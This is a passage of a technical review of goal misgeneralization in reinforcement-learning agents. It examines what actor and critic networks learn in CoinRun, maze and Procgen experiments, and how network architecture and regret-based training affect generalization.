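Here Δ_t is a discounted sum of TD errors, which estimates the advantage. The first part is a policy-gradient update with the KL penalty, and the second is the critic's regression. Reducing a single error therefore trains an actor and a critic together. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (Richemond, 2017) reaches the same result with a shorter argument that is rigorous for single-step problems and heuristic in general.

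The equivalence holds under several conditions. The policy must be the Boltzmann policy of Q at every update, and the agent must sample its actions from it. The returns must include the KL costs of later steps, which common policy-gradient implementations leave out. The critic's error must have a weight of 1/τ relative to the policy's, which is 100 at the usual τ of 0.01. Ordinary A2C uses about 0.5, and Schulman and colleagues found that learning became unstable at 100 with either method. Even then, the two gradients match only on average. With A2C's usual weighting, the two methods' learning curves on Atari games were almost identical in most cases.

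PPO doesn't meet these conditions exactly, because it clips its updates and makes several passes over data from an older policy. DQN doesn't either, because it takes the highest estimate and learns from stored data.

Even an agent that met all these conditions could move away from the state it values most. In the Atari experiments, V and π were separate outputs of one network, and the formula combined them into Q. Any pair of outputs gives a valid Q. Suppose that in cell 10 the state value is 7, τ is 0.01, and the policy steps right with probability 0.99. The formula gives Q-values of about 7.007 for right and 6.961 for left. These favor right, as the policy does, because the formula derives them from the policy. But looking one step ahead with the agent's state values gives 4.5 for right and 9 for left.

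Under the equivalence, behaviour and action values therefore agree in every state, but only because the policy defines the differences between those values. The state values can still generalize differently from the policy. Training pushes state values and policy towards consistency on the steps the agent takes, and the agent never took a step from cell 10.

### What comparisons between algorithms have found

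Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) ran the closest experimental test in *Bad Habits*, training DQN and PPO agents in three small grid worlds. In one, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has settled on a separate path for each colour, its location also shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the memory and still choose correctly.

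In the test version, ice pushes the agent from one path to the other. After this push, PPO agents could no longer choose the right goal. Their test returns rose early in training, then fell once the policy settled on its preferred paths. DQN agents performed optimally in both versions, even long after they converged. The other two mazes showed the same pattern, with results averaged over 10 random seeds. In one, the agent learned to infer from its position that it already had a key, and in the other, it learned to ignore which row it was in.

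Suau and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, so it may not show that acting on value estimates is safer. PPO learns only from its current policy's recent episodes, in which location and signal always agree. DQN learned from a store of 100,000 past steps, many from earlier policies that wandered. When the researchers cut the store to 10,000 steps, DQN's test performance fell as well. Those agents still chose the action with the highest estimate, so the estimates themselves must have come to favour the wrong choices.

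More varied behaviour helped both methods. DQN with the small store handled the ice if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO's test performance in the Frozen T-Maze stayed high when a random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time, but random noise wasn't enough in the maze with the key. These results measure returns, so they don't show how closely PPO's critic agreed with its policy. The correlations came from the agents' own habits, whereas in CoinRun the designers built the proxy into the levels.

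Other evidence extends the finding of goal misgeneralization beyond PPO, but it does not compare families of methods. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with V-MPO, another method that learns from its current policy and has separate policy and value outputs. Its agents also ran to the end of the level, and they earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy can pursue a proxy and still be nearly optimal if the proxy rarely conflicts with the intended goal in training. Their theorem applies to any method that approximately maximizes expected return, so it does not distinguish between the families.

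No published study appears to compare goal misgeneralization across all these families, or to measure how far values and behaviour diverge in each. The table's ranking is based on reasoning about the update and decision rules.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents, all with PPO, to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then gave them choices between 276 pairs of objects. For agents trained without distractor objects, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of pairs held out from the fitting. The formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one object, just as the Boltzmann policy does with action values. PPO agents can therefore behave as though they were comparing values, even though no part of the algorithm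 compares values when they act. Brown and Young inferred the scores from the agents' choices, so the scores describe the policy and may differ from a critic's output.

Brown and Young name action-value methods such as DQN as an important next step. A comparison would need to hold the training data constant, because the training data explained the difference in the grid worlds. For example, DQN and a version of SAC with discrete actions could learn from the same stored steps. A researcher could then put both in an extended corridor and compare each agent's choices with its own action estimates.

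## What critics showed in CoinRun, maze and related tests

*Understanding RL Vision*, an early analysis of a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels, used attribution maps to highlight the parts of an image that affect the critic's output. The maps seemed to show that the critic gave the coin positive value. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) then ran the published agent in levels with the coin in a random place. The agent went to the end of the level and got the coin only when it ran into it by chance. On this evidence, the agent's critic might have been right while its policy was wrong.

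But the maps came from levels in which the coin was next to the end wall. jbkjr and Langosco used the same tools on levels with randomly placed coins to find out whether the critic still valued a coin elsewhere. The coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. They also repeated the search for features, patterns of activity inside the network that researchers identify from the images that trigger them most strongly. On ordinary levels, one feature clearly seemed to detect coins. On the new levels, the images for several features contained coins, some of them alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive because the network seemed sensitive to the coin, but in a way that depended on the coin's surroundings.

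Jacob Hilton, the first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, commented on the 2021 post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he saw several possible reasons for the coin's disappearance from the maps:

- The agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which draws grey squares in the top left of the image. The test levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't, so the images differed from training in more than the coin's position.
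- jbkjr and Langosco had used the test levels both to choose the most important features and to measure attribution. A coin feature could still have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the new ones.
- A real drop in attribution could arise early in the network, if it responded less to a coin in an unusual place, or later, if that response had less effect on the value estimate. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
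- The example images show only what activates a feature most. One feature in *Understanding RL Vision* had buzzsaws in all its example images but often responded to platforms without any.

Given these objections, it is unclear how much the critic responded to a displaced coin. jbkjr and Langosco got a clearer result by plotting the value estimate through one episode. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the end wall was almost within reach. A commenter asked whether they had tried this with more than one episode.

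### Average values with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues answered that question in their 2022 paper by averaging value estimates over 950 images. They used their original CoinRun agent, which had trained for 200 million time steps. Its actor and critic were small networks on top of a shared convolutional torso. The agent had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so its value estimate depended only on the current frame.

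The images came from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's average value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin's presence made no discernible difference at any stage. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic assigned high value to the proxy of reaching the end of the level rather than to the coin.

The CoinRun critic's estimate stayed high on images of the end of the level without a coin. The agent is about to collect nothing there, and if the coin is somewhere behind it, the policy will not go back, so an accurate critic would give an estimate close to zero. A critic that responded only to visible coins would do the same, so the high estimate counts against both possibilities. High estimates at the end of a level are not in themselves evidence of a mistake, since on the training levels an accurate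 critic would also give its highest estimates there.

We can infer much less from the same null result in the middle of a level. On the training levels, the coin is still off-screen to the right at that point, so a high estimate is reasonable when no coin is in view. If a coin is in view, the agent may run into it and collect 10 points, or jump over it and collect nothing, so an accurate estimate could be higher or lower than usual.

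Even if a critic's value estimates tracked the coin perfectly, they might barely change in response to a coin in mid-level. At CoinRun's discount factor of 0.999, a coin 10 steps away is worth 9.90 and one 60 steps away is worth 9.42. If the critic values an unseen coin as though it were 60 steps ahead, moving the coin to within 10 steps would raise the estimate by only about half a point, apart from any change in the risk of dying on the way, and that difference would be easy to miss.

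The 95% confidence intervals for the end-of-level comparison are consistent with a small effect of the coin. The paper does not specify whether each image with a coin had a matching image without one. If the two groups came from different levels, other differences between the levels could have hidden a small effect. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents' behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, but they do not give critic results for each seed. Still, if the critic had relied mainly on the coin, its value estimates at the end wall should have been much lower without the coin, and they were not.

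### What the attribution maps add

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps for their own agent. They calculated the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. They then averaged over the colour channels, scaled each map by its largest value and blurred it.

In both training and test levels, the maps showed large attributions for the end wall, and occasionally for the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The direction of the effect was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value estimate, even though they kill the character. Langosco and colleagues therefore used only the size of each attribution. They concluded that the wall appeared more important to the critic than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

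This fits the averages, since a coin with a small influence could show up in a map without producing a detectable difference across 950 images. A gradient also measures the effect of changing the pixels slightly, whereas removing a coin replaces all of its pixels at once. Removing the coin more directly tests whether the critic values it.

### Running through the end wall

Langosco and colleagues used the permeable wall to separate a goal of moving right from a goal of reaching the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th time step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was on the training levels.

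They concluded that the policy's proxy was "move right" and the critic's was "move to the wall". They described the policy as having learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They attributed the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the actor and critic tend to generalize differently from the same training.

The evidence about the policy is strong, because if the agent had stopped or turned back at the wall 3% of the time, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing 114 crossings in a row. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain the agent's ordinary behaviour, but this test rules out a policy that aims to stay at the wall.

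The critic's result is harder to interpret because the agent had never been beyond an end wall in training, so nothing had determined what the critic should output there. The lower estimates beyond the wall may show that the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, or they may be an arbitrary response to unfamiliar images. If there was no coin left to collect, the true value was zero on both sides of the wall, so the lower estimates were also more accurate than the peak before it.

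Langosco and colleagues argue that a policy consistent with the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. Their argument assumes that the policy tries to reach states with high value estimates, which PPO does not train it to do. The permeable-wall test shows that the two parts generalized differently, but it does not show that the critic was training the policy toward a goal that the policy failed to learn. The policy could have learned to move right directly from the rewards, without first learning the critic's proxy.

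jbkjr and Langosco suggest a reason why the policy might have learned this particular proxy. Moving as far right as possible is simple to express in terms of actions, and it doesn't require the network to recognize any particular object. The critic, as in the corridor, has to output different numbers at different stages of a level, so it needs something in the image that indicates progress, and the end wall is a good candidate. But neither paper tested the explanation, for example by training agents in levels that run in different directions.

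### Training with some coins in random places

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels where some coins were placed randomly. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end. Raising that percentage reduced these failures further. A commenter on the 2021 post read its graph as showing that 2% was enough to cut the failure rate to a third.

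The same commenter noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins rose. He suggested that the agents might have learned they had to do something more complicated than go right, but not become competent enough to do it. If so, some of the reduction in goal misgeneralization would come from agents failing before they reached the end, rather than from agents going for the coin.

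To interpret the failure rates, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. They made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent touched its location. Even the agent that had trained with every coin at the end missed visible coins less often than this baseline predicts. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on its actions, although the agent usually ran past it. The 950 images also don't establish that the critic ignored the coin completely.

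Langosco and colleagues report how the agents trained with a few randomly placed coins behaved, but not what their critics output. Those outputs would be worth measuring, since a critic may learn from rare exceptions before the policy does.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in three other tasks, but their paper examines the critic only in CoinRun. In the first maze task, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

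A few exceptions did not correct this as quickly as they had in CoinRun. In further experiments, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved the agent's performance in fully random mazes, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Unlike in CoinRun, a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese in all of these training mazes, so it often needs only a short search to find it.

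The second maze task had no useful location cue. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The 2021 post describes an earlier version in which an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. In both versions, the agent followed colour rather than shape.

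The critic's value estimate would be fairly easy to interpret here. If the gem were removed and a red line were one step away, a high estimate would suggest that the critic had learned to value lines, and a low estimate would suggest that it relied on colour. But a low estimate could also be a correct prediction that the agent would walk away from the line.

In the third task, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest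 of the episode there instead of opening the remaining chests.

High estimates near keys would not show that this agent's critic had the wrong goal, because an accurate critic also gives high values to things that help the agent get reward. A better test would use a key the agent doesn't need, such as a third key when it already holds two and only two chests remain. If the agent makes a ten-step detour to fetch that key, both rewards arrive ten steps later, so an accurate critic's estimate would fall by about 1%. A critic that responds to keys in general would raise its estimate instead.

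Brown and Young cite *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), in which Mini, Turner and colleagues used interpretability methods to find circuits that influence what a maze-solving agent pursues. These methods could show which objects affect the policy even in mazes where several goals lead to the same path. To show a gap between the actor and the critic, a researcher would also have to examine the value estimates in the same mazes.

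### Values inferred from choices

Brown and Young also write of their maze agents' "values", meaning scores fitted to the agents' choices. The mazes were 8 by 8, and the goal was an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. To measure an agent's preferences, Brown and Young ran it in 100 mazes for each pair of objects and counted how often it reached each object first.

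Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, the opposite of the result in the maze with the yellow line, but this depended on the objects. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Which proxy an agent learns can therefore depend on details of the images, so a result from one pair of colours and shapes may not hold for another.

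The order of training also mattered. Agents that had learned a second goal still tended to pursue objects that shared a colour or shape with the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that already pursued red objects could reach a red cross without learning much about crosses.

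To predict these preferences from the training alone, Brown and Young built a simple model called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten adjustable numbers, w, and gives each object a value

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's colour and shape, and S is a matrix that determines how easily the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. When only one object is present, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). It then simulates training by repeatedly changing w in the direction

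(1 − τv) σ(v)[1 − σ(v)] Sᵀφ

where τ controls how reliably the simulated agent pursues its goal. The middle term is p(1 − p), the same factor that slowed the actor's learning in the corridor. The updates stop entirely when v = 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this is a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time.

The fitted matrix also predicts how a preference spreads. If the starting values are zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value, but a red ring only about 25%. After training on a red diamond, the figures are 42% for a blue diamond and 47% for a red ring. These predictions reproduce the difference between the two agents above.

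Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to all 298 agents. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices, and compared it with simpler alternatives. They also fitted the models only to agents that had trained on one goal, and tested them on agents that had trained on two:

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-goal agents after fitting to one-goal agents |
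|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier goals clearly help to predict its later choices, but the order of those goals helps less. The evidence comes from one type of network in one kind of maze, and each agent was trained with only one random seed.

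These agents did have a critic, a single-layer value head on top of the torso it shared with the policy, but Brown and Young do not report its estimates. A researcher could compare the two kinds of value directly by placing each object one step from the agent and checking whether the critic's estimates rank the objects in the same order as the agent's choices. With the agents' discount factor of 0.95, the correct value is 1 when the goal is one step away and about −2 in a maze where the agent will never find a goal.

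If the actor and critic agreed, that would suggest they had generalized from the goal in similar ways. The critic's forecasts could still be wrong, because most of the test objects never gave any reward. For an agent trained on two goals, the comparison could also show whether the first goal still influenced the critic as well as the policy.

### Using regret to find the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent goal misgeneralization by training agents on the levels where the agents had the most room to improve. They measured room to improve as regret, the optimal value minus the policy's value at the start of a level (V* − V^π).

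Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a method that aims for minimax regret. An adversary chooses the levels that maximize the agent's regret, and the agent learns to minimize it. If the agent ignored cheese outside the corner, the adversary would choose more such levels until the agent learned to fetch it. They prove that any policy within ε of the best solution to this problem also comes within ε of the best possible return on any new mixture of levels from the same set. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the levels with the highest regret, which is difficult in practice.

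They tested two approximations of this adversary. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the usual training mixture, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on the stored levels. ACCEL does the same, but also creates new levels by making small edits to stored ones. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse, but not the cheese out of the corner.

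The researchers trained PPO agents with networks similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. In one task, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the agent's input represented the dish six times to encourage the agent to follow it. The third task used keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the goal and proxy conflicted, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

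In the corner task, ordinary training avoided goal misgeneralization only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. With either regret-based method, 1% was enough, and some versions needed less. ACCEL performed best when the researchers calculated the highest possible return exactly. It then avoided goal misgeneralization in all three tasks, at every nonzero share of levels with a conflict that they tested. When they allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese, it could succeed even if the original training levels contained no conflicts.

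This success depended on good estimates of regret. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task when it used the highest return achieved so far to estimate the best possible return, which was a poor estimate in that task. Tests in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions, showed that even successful agents trained with certain methods had not learned to fetch it from some positions.

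Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret from returns or from an exact solution of the maze, not from the critic. They mention using a value network as future work. Whether this would help depends on what the critic tracks and whether it is used to estimate the best achievable return or the policy's own return.

In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, behind the agent in cell 3, the regret is 9 because the policy collects nothing. If a coin-based critic estimated the policy's return, it would output 9 and the estimated regret would be zero, so the adversary would overlook the level. If the same critic instead estimated the best possible return, and the researchers measured the policy's actual return, the estimated regret would be correct.

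A wall-based critic would output 5.31 in the same position. If that value were used as the estimate of the best possible return, it would also reveal a problem, because the policy collects nothing. But the critic would also output 5.31 in a corridor with no coin, where the true regret is zero. The adversary would then waste training on levels that no policy could solve. The CoinRun critic would probably cause this false alarm, since its estimates stayed high at the end wall when the coin was missing.

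The maze agents are also more likely than the original CoinRun agent to have a critic that is right while the policy is wrong. An agent trained in the ordinary way, with the cheese away from the corner in 1% of levels, still went to the corner. It trained for 200 million steps in episodes of at most 128 steps, so it played more than 1.5 million episodes, and the cheese was away from the corner in roughly 15,000 or more of them. The critic therefore had many chances to learn that reaching the corner was not enough, and the agent's input marked the position of the cheese separately from everything else. A researcher could test whether the critic learned this by comparing its value estimates when the cheese is in the corner, on the mouse's route to the corner, and well away from that route.

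## What shared and separate networks encode

If a maze agent's critic has learned where the cheese is, that information may be stored in layers the policy also uses or in a separate network that only the critic uses. The agent's architecture determines which, and so affects what examining the critic can reveal about the policy.

### Two ways to connect an actor and a critic

In a shared network, one torso feeds two small output layers, or heads, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. Both training signals change the torso, whose weights, η, move in the direction

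∇_η J_π − c ∇_η L_V

where J_π is PPO's policy objective, L_V is the critic's squared error, and c is the weight on that error, for example 0.5. Once the policy is nearly deterministic, the first term is close to zero on average, so the critic's errors do most of the work of shaping the torso.

With separate networks, the actor and critic each have their own torso, and the critic's gradient changes only the critic's torso. The critic then affects the actor only through the estimated advantages. A third arrangement uses one torso but blocks the critic's gradient before it reaches the shared layers, so the value head can use the features without changing them.

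Sharing a network between the actor and critic saves memory and lets each use features learned from training the other. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) lists three drawbacks. The designer has to choose a weight, c, to balance the two objectives, training on one objective can interfere with the other, and the actor and critic have to learn from the same data for about the same number of passes.

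### Backgrounds that predict the return

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) identified another drawback. They compared two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right and reaching it gives a reward of 10. The opening images show the same layout, one on a black background and the other on blue, and the best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the opening states are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

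The rest of the level is out of view, so a critic can't predict this difference from the layout, but it can learn that a black background means a short level. The background has no effect on the return. In a shared network, however, the policy can also use the background feature that the critic learned, and it may then behave badly on a new level with an unfamiliar background.

To test this, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels but had larger value errors. This fits the argument but is weak evidence, because more levels would make values harder to memorize and improve generalization in any architecture. Their second experiment isolates the cause better. They gave the agent a separate critic and trained the policy's network to predict advantages as an extra task. When they trained that network to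 predict values instead, scores on new levels fell in the four games they tested.

The extra task mattered because separate networks could fail badly without it. Raileanu and Fergus report that Cobbe and colleagues had earlier tested fully separate networks and seen no visible progress in many Procgen games. Policy gradients are noisy, and an actor that learns from images seems to need a second, steadier signal to develop useful features.

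### Training the two parts in turns

Cobbe and colleagues' phasic policy gradient (PPG) provides that signal in a separate phase of training. During the policy phase, a separate actor and critic train much as in PPO. During the auxiliary phase, a second value head on the actor's torso learns to predict the same returns as the critic, while a KL penalty keeps the action probabilities close to their previous values. Value information therefore enters the actor's torso with little immediate effect on behaviour.

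The policy and the critic needed different amounts of training. One pass over each batch was nearly always best for the policy, whereas more value training in the auxiliary phase improved results up to about six passes. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance. A single-torso version that blocked the critic's gradient during the policy phase did almost as well as the two-torso version.

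Delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), from Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also uses one torso. The policy phase holds the critic's outputs still while the policy learns, and the auxiliary phase then trains the critic on a larger store of data. The aim is to stop the critic from memorizing the states it has just seen. Moon and colleagues measured memorization by the "stiffness" between two states, the cosine of the angle between their value-loss gradients:

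ρ(s, s′) = ∇L_V(s) · ∇L_V(s′) / (‖∇L_V(s)‖ ‖∇L_V(s′)‖)

A stiffness near 1 means correcting the value estimate for one state also helps with the other. A low stiffness means the network adjusts to each state more or less independently. In PPG critics, stiffness fell in most games as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200. The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that DCPG critics had higher stiffness than PPG critics in 12 of the 16 games.

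These methods can improve the policy while making the critic's estimates less accurate. Because a DCPG critic lags behind its policy, its estimates for the first state of a level were too low early in training, though they caught up with the true returns in most games. Moon and colleagues also tried restraining PPG critics directly, with a lower discount factor or a penalty on large outputs. Both changes raised the agents' scores, but the critics were still biased when training ended. A low estimate from such a critic may therefore result from the training method rather than from what the critic tracks.

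Comparisons between the methods depend on tuning. With PPO's score on new levels set at 100, Raileanu and Fergus report 162 for their separate networks with advantage prediction and 152 for PPG. When Moon and colleagues used one group of settings for all games, the separate networks with advantage prediction scored 137 and PPG scored 160.

### What each torso retains

Garcin and colleagues, who described the assembly-line inspector, directly measured how actor and critic features differ. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG agents with shared and with separate torsos on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. They also ran experiments on four simulated robot-control tasks with distracting videos in the background.

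Their measurements use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent trains on 200 equally common levels, features that narrow the level down to 100 candidates carry one bit about its identity, and features that identify it exactly carry about 7.6 bits. At the end of training, Garcin and colleagues sampled 4,096 steps of play and estimated four quantities:

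- how much the features reveal about which training level the agent is in
- how much they reveal about the return the agent went on to collect
- how much the features of two successive states reveal about the action taken between them
- how much the features of one state reveal about those of the next

The assembly line example shows why an actor and a critic should differ on these measures. If each correct decision earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the agent makes no mistakes, then the values before each decision on a line of four parts are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

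The actor's features need only distinguish "accept" from "reject", so they identify every action but contain no information about whether the next part is sound. The critic's features distinguish the values. A value of 4 is always followed by a 3, whichever action the agent took, so successive features are tightly linked but contain no information about the action. They also contain more information about the level than the actor's features do, because a value of 9 can occur only on a line with at least nine parts.

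Trained PPO agents in Procgen differed in much the same way. The changes below are relative to the features of a shared network:

| Information in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the training level | −20% | +35% |
| Return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Action between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Link between successive states | −96% | +324% |

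When the networks were separated, the link between successive states nearly vanished from the actor's features and more than quadrupled in the critic's. Garcin and colleagues found the same kind of specialization in PPG and DCPG. They argue that a shared torso generally can't be ideal for both actor and critic, and that this may explain the benefit of separation better than gradient interference does. Extra capacity doesn't seem to be the reason, because a PPO agent with separate networks outperformed one with a shared network and four times as many parameters.

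That success conflicts with the failure of fully separate networks in the earlier tests. Garcin and colleagues trained the separate actor for one pass over each batch and the separate critic for nine, whereas they trained both parts of the shared network for three. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the amount of training rather than the architecture.

Less information about the level should help a policy on new levels. Garcin and colleagues prove that the average drop in return from the training levels to new ones is at most

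√(2D² I / |L|)

where I is the information in the actor's features about the level, |L| is the number of training levels, and no value exceeds D/2 in size. For 200 levels and returns of up to 10, this comes to 2√I, or 4.6 points if the features identify the level exactly (I is in natural units here, so its maximum is ln 200, or 5.3).

But the bound covers only new levels from the same generator, and in CoinRun those levels also have the coin beside the end wall. A feature that detects the wall works in all of them and carries little information about which level the agent is in, so an actor could discard everything specific to its training levels and still run past a coin that has been moved.

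### How a separate critic still affects the actor

The table shows that the separate actor's features carried 37% more information about the return, although no value gradient reached them. The actor could have become better at extracting this information, or it could have collected observations that contained more of it.

Garcin and colleagues distinguished these explanations by dividing the information in the features by the information in the images. The shared torso retained 89.3% of the images' information about the return, and the separate actor retained 90.1%, which is not a significant difference. The images had changed because, with a separate critic, the policy visited states whose images contained more information about the return.

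Their experiment giving the critic an extra learning objective supported this. When the objective arranged the critic's features by differences in value, the agent's observations in most cases contained more information about returns, but the share of that information the actor retained did not change significantly. They conclude that the critic biases the policy towards data that helps the critic learn. The objective lowered scores on its own but raised them sharply when the actor also predicted advantages.

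These agents used λ = 0.95, so the critic's errors about later states could have produced the bias, but Garcin and colleagues did not trace which errors were responsible. Whichever errors caused it, a separate actor and critic do not provide independent evidence of what the environment rewards, because the critic helped determine the actor's training data.

### One actor, with a critic that knows the level

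*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) examines a different kind of sharing. In this paper, a shared critic is one critic used for many levels without an input identifying the current level. The alternative gives the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number for each level.

Their smallest example has two environments that look identical at the moment of choice. In the easy environment, the better action earns a reward of 1 and the worse action earns 0.9. In the hard one, the rewards are 0.2 and 0. Once the policy favours the better action, a critic that can't distinguish the environments outputs about 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. The estimated advantage is then +0.3 for the worse action in the easy environment and −0.4 for the better action in the hard one. Both signs push the policy toward the worse action. The average update is still correct,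 as with any baseline, but the individual updates move the policy back and forth.

Liu and colleagues tested two critics that use the level number. The first scales and shifts its features for each level, and the second has a separate value head for each level on a shared torso. In BipedalWalker, which simulates a two-legged robot, they trained on 100 terrains and tested on 100 new ones. The average return was 90.7 with the ordinary critic, 155.6 with the first alternative and 190.4 with the second. Across the 16 Procgen games, average scores on new levels rose by 21.2% with the first and 40.8% with the second.

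Control experiments indicate that the level number caused the improvement. In BipedalWalker, making the ordinary critic about five times larger didn't help. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, adding heads but sending all data through one of them didn't help either. Giving each terrain a completely separate value network made learning much slower, so some sharing within the critic was useful. When the actor also received the level number, performance collapsed even on the training terrains.

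This design makes a critic harder to use as evidence afterwards. A new level has no number or value head. A researcher could move the coin within a training level and use that level's head, but that head learned with the coin in only one position, so it could predict the return from any landmark in the level, including the coin.

### What the architecture implies for critic readings

When the actor and critic share a torso, any torso feature that affects the value estimate is also available to the policy. The policy doesn't have to use that feature, and the CoinRun agent's actor and critic diverged despite their shared torso.

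For example, suppose both heads are linear, and one feature, c, is 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise. The value head multiplies c by 4, so the coin raises the value estimate by 4. The policy head multiplies c by 2 in the scores for both moving left and moving right. Action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the coin doesn't affect the choice between the two. If further training changed one of those two weights, the policy would start to respond to the coin without having to learn a new coin detector.

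When the actor and critic have separate torsos, a critic that responds to the coin doesn't show that the policy's network detects coins. Garcin and colleagues found that separate actors retain about 90% of the available information about returns, but this doesn't settle the question. They measured it on ordinary levels, and in CoinRun a feature that tracks only the wall could supply much of that information. A researcher could train a simple classifier to locate displaced coins from the actor's features. If it succeeded, the features would contain the coin's location, but the policy might still not use it.

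PPG agents allow another comparison because they have a value head on each torso. If the critic's estimate followed a displaced coin and the auxiliary head's estimate did not, the policy's torso might lack the coin feature, or it might have the feature but the auxiliary head doesn't use it.

### Changing one feature and measuring both outputs

The direct test is to change one internal feature and measure the effect on both the value estimate and the action probabilities. In a CoinRun agent with a shared torso, a researcher would start with pairs of images that differ only in whether they contain a coin. The average difference in the torso's activity between the two groups gives a candidate coin feature. The researcher would then process an image with a coin, replace that feature's activity with its coinless level, leave all other activity unchanged, and record both outputs. There are four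 possible results:

| Value estimate | Action probabilities | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stay the same | The critic uses the feature in these states and the policy does not |
| Changes | Change | Both use it |
| Stays the same | Change | Only the policy uses it |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | Neither uses it, or the network represents the coin in another way |

The states have to give the policy a real choice, such as whether to go for a coin on a platform that the agent could reach but usually passes. The researcher should compare scores as well as probabilities. If the policy moves right with a probability of 0.99, a change of 1 in the log-odds moves the probability only to 0.973 or 0.996, so a real effect could be missed. Changing a random combination of features by the same amount would show how much any change of that size moves the outputs. Repeating the test with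 a wall feature would show whether the critic relies on the wall more than on the coin.

The same method could test Hilton's suggestion that the displaced coin's weaker effect on the CoinRun critic might arise early or late in the network. A researcher would record the network's activity when the coin is beside the wall, then insert that activity while the agent views a displaced coin. If the value estimate rose, the cause would lie in the earlier layers; otherwise, it would more likely lie in the later ones.

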